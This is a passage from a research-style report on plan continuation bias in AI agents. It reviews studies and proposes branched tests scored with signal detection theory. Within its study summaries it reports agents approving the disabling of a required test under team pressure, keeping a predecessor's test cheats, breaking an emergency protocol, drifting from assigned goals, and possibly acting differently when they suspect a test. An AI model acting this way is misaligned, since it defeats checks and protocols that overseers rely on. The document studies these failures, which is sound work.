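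Other instructions are meant to improve the evidence an agent collects. Xiao and Yu repeated their experiment in which a user suggests the wrong author, this time with an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened contradicting documents only 1.5 points more often. It had usually opened them without the instruction, so the instruction probably changed how it used them. Qwen3-Next, which had often left them unopened, opened them 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points.

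MiniMax M2.5 also opened contradicting documents more often, by 7.0 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points, so reading more of the evidence does not guarantee a better decision. A different instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate, barely changed Qwen3-Next's accuracy. Neither instruction had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the wrong suggestion had not misled.

Xiao and Yu describe these trials as exploratory, and they compared the instructions only in runs where the user was wrong. An agent that searches for evidence against a correct suggestion might find a misleading document and drop the right answer. The nearest aviation counterpart, advising crews to ask themselves "What if our assumptions are wrong?", carries the same risk. A fuller trial would include correct suggestions and measure how often the instruction did harm.

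### Stating the cost of an error

An agent that knows how bad an error would be could work out for itself when to stop. DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong prediction is four times as bad as a handoff, which makes handing off the better choice when a prediction is less than 75 percent likely to be right. The prompt also gave that likelihood. The table shows how often two small models chose correctly between acting and handing off.

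| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

For Qwen, neither change did much without the other. A model can make little use of the cost ratio unless it does the calculation, and it cannot work out how bad the user considers an error just by reasoning more.

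The researchers then trained Qwen further on worked examples of this rule. Each example showed how to take the probability of being right, $p$, from the prompt, multiply $1-p$ by the cost ratio, and hand off if the result was greater than 1. After training, the model made the right choice in almost every case, including in film recommendation tasks, which it had not been trained on.

When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model usually made one up, typically between 75 and 85 percent. Its decisions at a cost ratio of four were right only 48 to 68 percent of the time. It had learned the calculation but not how to estimate its own chances of being right. An agent halfway through a plan would have the same problem, because its history rarely contains a reliable value of $p$.

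Go-around policy uses fixed limits instead of estimates. Stating costs lets an agent make exceptions, but its estimates must be good enough to identify them.

### Replanning and tracking beliefs

A harness can also require a review of the plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) built agents that wrote a list of subgoals for a task on a live website and worked through them in order. A separate model call checked whether the agent had achieved each subgoal. If the agent failed repeatedly, it had to decide whether the plan could be saved. It then either planned new steps from its current position or wrote a new plan from the beginning.

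These checks work somewhat like the heights at which a flight crew must confirm that its landing approach is stable. They prompt a review at set points, so the agent does not have to notice that one is due. According to Aghzal and colleagues, a single round of replanning substantially increased the success of GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, but helped Gemini 2.5 Flash very little. GPT-5 nano's new plans were less like the ones people had written, but it completed more of their subgoals, perhaps because it had now seen how the website worked.

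Replanning also gives an agent another attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra actions. Replanning cannot help much if the agent cannot carry out a good plan. Even with plans written by people, GPT-5 nano succeeded at only 36.4 percent of tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page.

*Belief-State Engine* proposes a different kind of support, a program outside the model that lists the possible states of the world and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each after every result. The program shows the model only these probabilities and withholds the history. This might also weaken the influence of past work, because an agent cannot imitate past actions it cannot see, but the trial did not test that.

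One of the trial's tasks was a game with two doors and a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85 percent of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe is worth

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5.$$

After two sounds that agree, the agent has a 97 percent chance of being right and opening the door is worth about 6.7, so it should gather more evidence before it commits.

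GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, opened a door on its first turn in all 40 runs and chose correctly in 32 (80 percent). Its results were the same when it kept a written summary of its beliefs. When it received the calculated probabilities instead, it listened 1.45 times on average and chose correctly in 38 runs. In another 25 runs with those probabilities, it chose correctly in 21 (84 percent), so the improvement in success is uncertain. The change in behaviour is clearer, because the model listened before acting in both sets of runs with the probabilities.

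In a harder task, attacking a simulated computer network, the calculated probabilities did not clearly improve the results. The method also requires someone to list every possible state and specify how likely each result is in each state. That is feasible for two doors but not for most of the work people give agents. The aviation counterpart is a display that projects where an aircraft will stop, which the crew of flight 1455 did not have.

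### A second agent as challenger

A second agent could act as the monitoring pilot if it is willing to keep objecting. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in small teams where a scripted teammate created a problem. The study measured how well each model responded, but not whether adding an agent that objects improved a team's results.

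In one group of tasks, a senior teammate becomes absorbed in a minor issue as the main deadline approaches, like a crew that loses track of the flight while dealing with a small fault. The model has to get the team back to the main task before the deadline. GPT-6 Astra did so in 94 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Argon in 67 percent and gpt-oss-120b in 22 percent. These figures include only tasks that the model could solve alone. In most failures, the model recognised the problem at some point but did not resolve it.

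Another task is closer to an abort rule that a crew agrees on in advance. In a simulated hospital, a team has failed three times to insert a breathing tube. The emergency protocol forbids a fourth attempt and requires a different procedure, but a teammate asks to try again. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro never agreed when only one teammate asked. When others supported the request, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed in up to 6 percent of runs and Kimi K3.1 Pro in up to 8 percent. GLM-5.3 agreed in 19 percent of runs when one teammate asked and in 42 percent when fifteen others joined in. In one run, GLM-5.3 first refused, then allowed the attempt as an exception to the rule it had just cited.

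Every run included the protocol, so the experiment cannot show how much the rule helped. It does show that a model may give way when the rest of the team wants to continue. A related software task suggests that agreement among teammates matters more than their number. Opus 5.5 approved switching off a required test in 43 percent of runs when fifteen teammates supported the request, but in only 8 percent when they were neutral. A challenger may therefore be less useful in a group that discusses the plan until everyone agrees. Two models that decided together about a failing investment escalated their commitment to it in nearly every run, although the paper reporting this gives conflicting figures.

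Replacing the agent may not solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues had models take over from a weaker one that had cheated on a test or written a false record. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic handled 81 percent of these takeovers correctly, compared with 97 percent when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat.

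In a small follow-up, the researchers showed the new model what its predecessor had changed. When the predecessor had edited a test, the new model kept the edit in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17. When the predecessor had written special code to pass a faulty test, the new model still kept that code in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22. A new agent may still accept the work it inherits, even though it has no past effort of its own to protect.

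## How to test an agent for plan continuation bias

An agent can stick to a failing plan for several reasons, so a test for plan continuation bias has to compare versions of a task that differ in only one respect. The test can use the database move described earlier. Success is worth 100, failure is worth −60, each remaining step subtracts 1, and a slower, safer route is worth 60.

### Choosing a scenario

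Accident and incident reports can suggest situations to test, although they can't show how often those situations arise. At Little Rock, the warnings came in pieces, the crew had enough fuel to divert, and they changed how they would land without discussing whether to land at all. A scenario for an agent could keep these features by spreading warnings about the database across different steps, keeping the safe route open, and letting the agent adjust the details of the copying. The tester should decide in advance which adjustments, such as copying in smaller batches, don't count as a change of plan.

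Obstacles for a test can also come from records of software faults. Chen and colleagues took the obstacles in their repair benchmark from documented operating-system errors, failures of the isolated environments where agents run code, and problems that arose while developers were training coding agents.

The tester also has to know when switching is right, and can arrange this by giving the agent a log of 1,000 earlier database moves. Suppose 950 succeeded and 50 failed, and the row counts did not match in 95 of the successes and 20 of the failures. These counts give the same odds as before, so one mismatch is not quite enough to justify switching. Switching is justified if the agent also sees a second, independent warning that is twice as common before failures as before successes.

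### Branching a run

The agent should do the first part of the work itself. The tester then saves the history and the state of the server, and starts two versions from that point. The next check returns both warnings in one version and normal results in the other. Everything before the check is identical, so any difference in what the agent does next comes from the warnings or from chance.

An agent's results on the same test can vary widely by chance, so each version of a test needs many runs. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, ran each of 12 models three times on each of 73 simulated aircraft emergencies. In 30.6 percent of model-emergency pairs, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once.

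Results from the version without counter-evidence can change how to interpret results from the other version. Ye included such a version in the scheduling test, where the reliable group of tools changes without warning. The table shows the share of calls that went to the reliable group over the same 25 turns.

| Model | No change (%) | Change to a new group (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
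| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86 | 40 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70 | 23 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 25 | 27 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40 | 17 | 23 |

The change reduced MiMo's share of calls to the reliable group by less than it did for any other model. MiMo looks the least adaptable only because its share after the change is the lowest, and that share was already just 40 percent when nothing had changed.

The alternative plan also has to work. Yuan and colleagues checked each emergency with two simple programs. One did nothing and had to score zero, and the other followed a reference solution and had to reach every goal without breaking a safety rule. The database test could be checked with one program that always finishes the original plan and another that always takes the safe route. On average, finishing the plan should earn more without the warnings, and the safe route should earn more with them. If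 finishing the plan earns more even with the warnings, agents that continue despite them are making the better choice.

### What to vary

By varying the strength of the evidence, the tester can find the point at which an agent switches half the time. In the database example, the agent should switch once the combined warnings are about 4.4 times as likely before a failure as before a success. An agent that switches half the time only when they are 16 times as likely needs too much evidence. If its switching rate also rises slowly as the evidence gets stronger, its judgement is noisy. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses this method to analyse when models act, plotting how often they act against the strength of the evidence and measuring the curve's slope and halfway point.

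The test should also vary when the warnings arrive. Both could arrive at step 5, or one at step 2 and the other at step 5. Either way, the agent has the same information after step 5. If it switches plans less often when the warnings come separately, it may be judging each one alone.

Varying the number of steps left is harder, because it changes the value of continuing. With two steps left instead of ten, continuing is worth 8 more. The tester can compensate by raising the value of the safe route from 60 to 68. The agent then gains as much by switching near the end as it did earlier, so if it switches less often, the effect of the remaining work on the value of continuing cannot be the reason. The same method works when switching requires undoing work. If the undoing lowers the value of switching by 8, raising the value of the safe route by 8 offsets this, and any change in behaviour shows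 that the agent gives extra weight to undoing work.

To learn whether it matters who did the earlier work, the tester can give agents the same saved history and tell some that it is their own and others that a different agent produced it. Three more comparisons help separate the possible causes of continuing.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The full record of past work, or a short summary with the same facts and warnings | The record of past work holds the agent to its plan |
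| Warnings the agent has to look for, or warnings in its next result | The agent misses evidence |
| An agent that acts, or a copy that only recommends what to do | The agent judges correctly but does not act on its judgement |

The first comparison also changes the length of the history, so it needs a neutral history of equal length as a control. In the last comparison, asking an agent for a recommendation may itself prompt it to review the plan, a step the acting agent never takes.

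### Scoring both kinds of error

Signal detection theory combines the rates of missed and unneeded switches into two measures. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the agent distinguishes runs that call for switching from runs that do not, and the criterion, $c$, measures whether it is biased towards staying or switching. The theory assumes that the agent switches when the case for switching seems stronger than some threshold. This perceived strength varies between runs, forming one bell curve for runs that call for switching and another for runs that do not. $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres.

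If $H$ is the share of runs in which the agent switches when it should, and $F$ the share in which it switches when it should not, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

with $z$ as before. These formulas assume that the two curves have the same width. The table compares two invented agents.

| Agent | Switches when it should (%) | Switches when it should not (%) | $d'$ | $c$ |
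|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 1.05 | 0 |

Both agents miss 30 percent of the needed switches, so a test with only failing plans would give them the same score. But A makes far more errors by continuing than by switching, and its positive $c$ means it leans towards continuing. B makes both errors equally often and leans neither way.

The sign of $c$ depends on what a study counts as a correct response. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* counts acting when one should as correct, so a positive $c$ means a lean towards holding back. If a study instead counts declining when one should as correct, a positive $c$ means a lean towards acting.

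In a small sample, an agent may never switch needlessly, which makes $z(F)$ minus infinity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a standard correction for such cases, adding half a run to each count and one run to each total, so that 0 out of 20 becomes 2.4 percent. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. The 95 percent interval for agent A's $c$ is roughly 0.3 to 0.8 with 100 runs of each version, but about 0 to 1.1 with 20. Runs of the same scenario resemble one another, so extra runs add less information than new scenarios do. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculated their intervals.

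### The best criterion

A positive $c$ is not always a fault. If few plans need changing, an agent should require stronger evidence before it switches. If missing a needed switch would be a disaster, it should require less. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that call for switching, $C_u$ the cost of an unneeded switch and $C_m$ the cost of a missed one. The criterion with the lowest average cost is

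$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_u}{C_m}\right).$$

An agent is biased towards continuing only if its $c$ is higher than $c^*$. In the database test, an unneeded switch replaces a plan worth 82 with one worth 60, a loss of 22. A missed switch leaves the agent on a plan worth 42.6 when the safe route is worth 60, a loss of 17.4. The table lists the best criterion for each agent under three sets of conditions.

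| Runs that call for switching | Cost of errors | Best $c$ for A | Best $c$ for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | As in the database test | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 20% | As in the database test | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 20% | A missed switch costs ten times as much as an unneeded one | −0.4 | −0.9 |

In the first row, A is too inclined to continue, and B is slightly too ready to switch. In the second, both switch too readily, although neither has changed its behaviour. At its best criterion, A would miss about 37 percent of the needed switches, more than it misses now. In the last row, both are biased towards continuing, including B, whose $c$ is exactly zero.

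In a typical test, the agent should switch plans in half the runs, but in ordinary work most plans may be sound. An agent well suited to ordinary work could therefore look biased in the test. The tester can reduce this problem by stating in the prompt how often plans fail and how harmful it is to keep a bad plan or abandon a good one, then checking whether the agent adjusts.

Changing the penalties for errors or the base rates should move the criterion, as it does in animals. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* describes how a larger reward for one answer shifts a monkey's criterion so that it gives that answer more often. Language models can adjust too. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether an AI had written a text. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 percent moved the criterion towards answering "AI"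 in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average. A measured criterion therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, not to the model in general. Models can also adjust by the wrong amount. Further training after the initial stage led five of six model families to give the stated share too much weight.

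### Agents that leave plans without cause

Some agents depart from their plans even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three openly released models write a plan and then carry out the task in an ordinary agent loop. A program checked whether each run contained all the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. According to the paper's summary, 22 to 45 percent of runs met this standard on simulated household tasks, web browsing and code repair, but the detailed results include a lower figure of 12.1 percent for Gemma 4 on code repair. On a second set of web tasks, 42 to 68 percent of runs met the standard.

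Agents kept longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps but only 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven.

Even people found it hard to judge whether an agent had kept to its plan during a run. Two people labelled 100 household runs and agreed on 71 percent of them. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa with each person was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

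The program also could not detect whether a departure was justified. If an agent plans to take a tomato from the fridge, finds none there and takes one from the worktop, it has broken its plan for a good reason. Other results from Oota and colleagues suggest that the value of revising a plan depends on the task. On the household tasks, all three models did better in a harness that revised the plan after each step than in one that followed the original plan throughout, but on code repair, two of the three did better with the fixed plan. The harnesses differed in other ways, such as the length of the plans, so revision may not be the only reason for these differences.

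Coding agents also depart from plans that someone else has set. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs by agents using four models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easier problems, where the description probably contained enough information. The two DeepSeek models often skipped steps or took them out of order. For two of the four models, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones.

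Following the plan could also do harm. In 31 combinations of model and bug, an agent consistently fixed the bug only when it had no plan. With the plan, the agents had typically written a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then repeatedly changed the code to satisfy that test. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates overall, but the plan in those runs suited the task. A branched test could check whether the same reminder makes an agent keep following a plan that has failed.

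A test has to distinguish replanning in response to evidence from drifting off a plan, because both can lead an agent to switch when its plan is failing. Suppose an agent abandons its plan in 60 percent of runs regardless of the evidence. It would make 60 percent of the needed switches, close to agent A's 70 percent. Testers could tell that its $d'$ is zero only by including runs in which the plan is sound, where it would also switch 60 percent of the time.

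### Goal drift

An agent with plan continuation bias may still have the right goal but keep to a plan that no longer serves it. In goal drift, the agent gradually moves away from the goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied goal drift in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using agents that traded simulated stocks. An agent might be told to minimise emissions but receive news and emails pressing it to pursue profit instead. If it then bought high-emission stocks, it had changed its plan but drifted from its goal.

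Another version of the experiment comes closer to plan continuation. The agent first had to pursue profit until the fund met a target, then return to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. If $\psi_e$ is the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks, and $\psi_b$ is the share for an agent that never had a profit phase, the score for drift through inaction is

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b).$$

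An agent that fails to sell is still following a plan whose purpose has ended, so the same behaviour could count as goal drift or as plan continuation. Longer profit phases led to more drift in all four models, which date from 2024. The agents may have kept to the earlier plan because of the work they had already done on it, but a longer phase also puts more text between the instructions and the decision. A neutral first phase of equal length would help separate these effects.

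A test should also score errors in both directions. The formula gives a zero whenever an agent ends with fewer high-emission stocks than the comparison agent, so an agent whose holdings varied at random around the right level would get a positive average score even if it had no tendency to drift.

### Does AeroCopilotBench test plan continuation?

*AeroCopilotBench* tests whether an agent can recall and carry out the handbook procedure for an emergency in one of two light aircraft. Although researchers first described plan continuation bias in pilots, this benchmark does not measure it. The fault is present from the start, so no earlier plan goes out of date, and there is no matched version without the fault. The captain flies the aircraft and decides where to land, and the prompt tells the agent to act without asking the captain clarifying questions. Eleven tasks involve an engine failure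 during take-off. Some call for aborting and others for continuing, but the engine has already failed when the run begins.

In some of the failed runs, an agent did carry on against evidence. During an electrical fire, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the standby battery on, so the fire kept burning. The fire warning appeared in all five of its later checks. The agent supposed that the warning might stay lit until a reset, opened the cabin vents, restored the power and ended the run. It continued with the procedure despite evidence that it should go back, but it may not have known how the warning worked.

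Yuan and colleagues reviewed 557 failed runs by four models and labelled the faults they found, including acting against such readings. The most common label, applied to 54.4 percent of the runs, was inconsistency, usually meaning that an agent skipped a step it had performed in another run of the same kind of emergency. This is another reason to compare rates over many runs before attributing a single failure to bias.

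### Threats to validity

An invented history gives every agent the same past, but a model may detect that the actions are unlike its own and give them less weight. Histories from an agent's own runs avoid this problem but differ from one another. Arike and colleagues made these histories more alike by rerunning the profit phase whenever an agent ended it with less than 95 percent of its portfolio in the expected stocks. This kept only runs in which the agent had followed the first plan closely, which may not be typical. A careful test would use both kinds of history and check whether the results agree.

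A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave more cautiously than usual. Branching does not remove this problem, because an agent that switches more readily in both versions will have a lower $c$, which is what the test is meant to measure. Ye used neutral wording and audited the experiment for signs that the models knew they were in a test, but an audit of what agents write can miss a suspicion they never express.

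An agent that continues because it was told to "finish tonight" may be obeying the user rather than showing plan continuation bias. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, mainly changed how readily models refused requests and had less effect on how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. A test should therefore include a neutral prompt, a prompt that presses the agent to finish, and a prompt that explicitly allows a change of plan.

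The tester knows what will go wrong, which makes early warnings look clearer than they were. Rules for what counts as sufficient evidence, such as the $t^*$ of Chen and colleagues, reduce this problem if the tester sets them before any runs, but they don't remove it, because someone who knows the answer still wrote them. Testers can check for it by showing people the history up to the decision, without the outcome, and asking whether they would switch. Others can also use a log of earlier cases, like the one in the database test, to recalculate when switching was right.

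Language models often do part of the scoring. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu and colleagues used a program to check whether agents had taken forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4 to judge their final messages. For the 132 pairs of tasks that only asked for a report, GPT-5.4's judgment decided the result. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 17 models tested, so it judged its own answers. A test for plan continuation can mostly avoid this problem by scoring tool calls, since the trajectory shows whether the agent booked a different flight or started the safe database route.

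Simulated worlds are also tidier than real ones. Language models wrote all 42 environments in *AgentAbstain*, and each tool always gives the same output in the same circumstances. Nearly every warning in a simulation may matter, because the tester put it there. Real systems produce many harmless warnings, and an agent that has learned to ignore most of them may do badly in a test but well in real use. Adding irrelevant warnings to both versions would make the test more realistic.

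Finally, a result from one harness may not apply to another. *AgentAbstain* ran GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models in OpenAI's harness, the Claude models in Anthropic's, the Gemini models in Google's, and the other six models in a fourth. Differences between the models could therefore be partly due to the harnesses. Ye repeated part of the scheduling test in a second harness and again found that some models committed to one group of tools while others kept several in use.

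### Reading a high continuation rate

Suppose an agent continues in 60 percent of the runs with both database warnings. It should have switched in all of these runs under the expected-value rule, so it made the worse choice in most of them. This result does not show why the agent continued, or whether it leans towards continuing in general.

If the agent also continues in 60 percent of the runs without warnings, the warnings did not change how often it continued. It may not have opened them, or it may have opened them and given them no weight. The trajectories can show which warnings appeared in the agent's history, and putting the warnings in the next result it receives would show whether it had trouble finding them.

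If the agent continues in 95 percent of the runs without warnings, it did respond to the evidence, with a $d'$ of 1.39 and a $c$ of 0.95. When half the runs in a test call for switching, the best criterion is about 0.2, so by that standard the agent is strongly biased towards continuing. If only one plan in five needed changing, the best criterion would be about 1.2, and the agent would be slightly too ready to switch. Its main weakness would then be in telling good plans from bad ones, and urging it to abandon plans sooner would make its results worse.

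A $c$ well above the best value is not enough to show that past work is the cause. The agent would also have to continue more often with a record of work on the plan than with a neutral record of the same length, given the same evidence and the same value for each option. If the two rates were equal, the bias would have to come from something else, such as the agent's training, its instructions or the way it weighs evidence.
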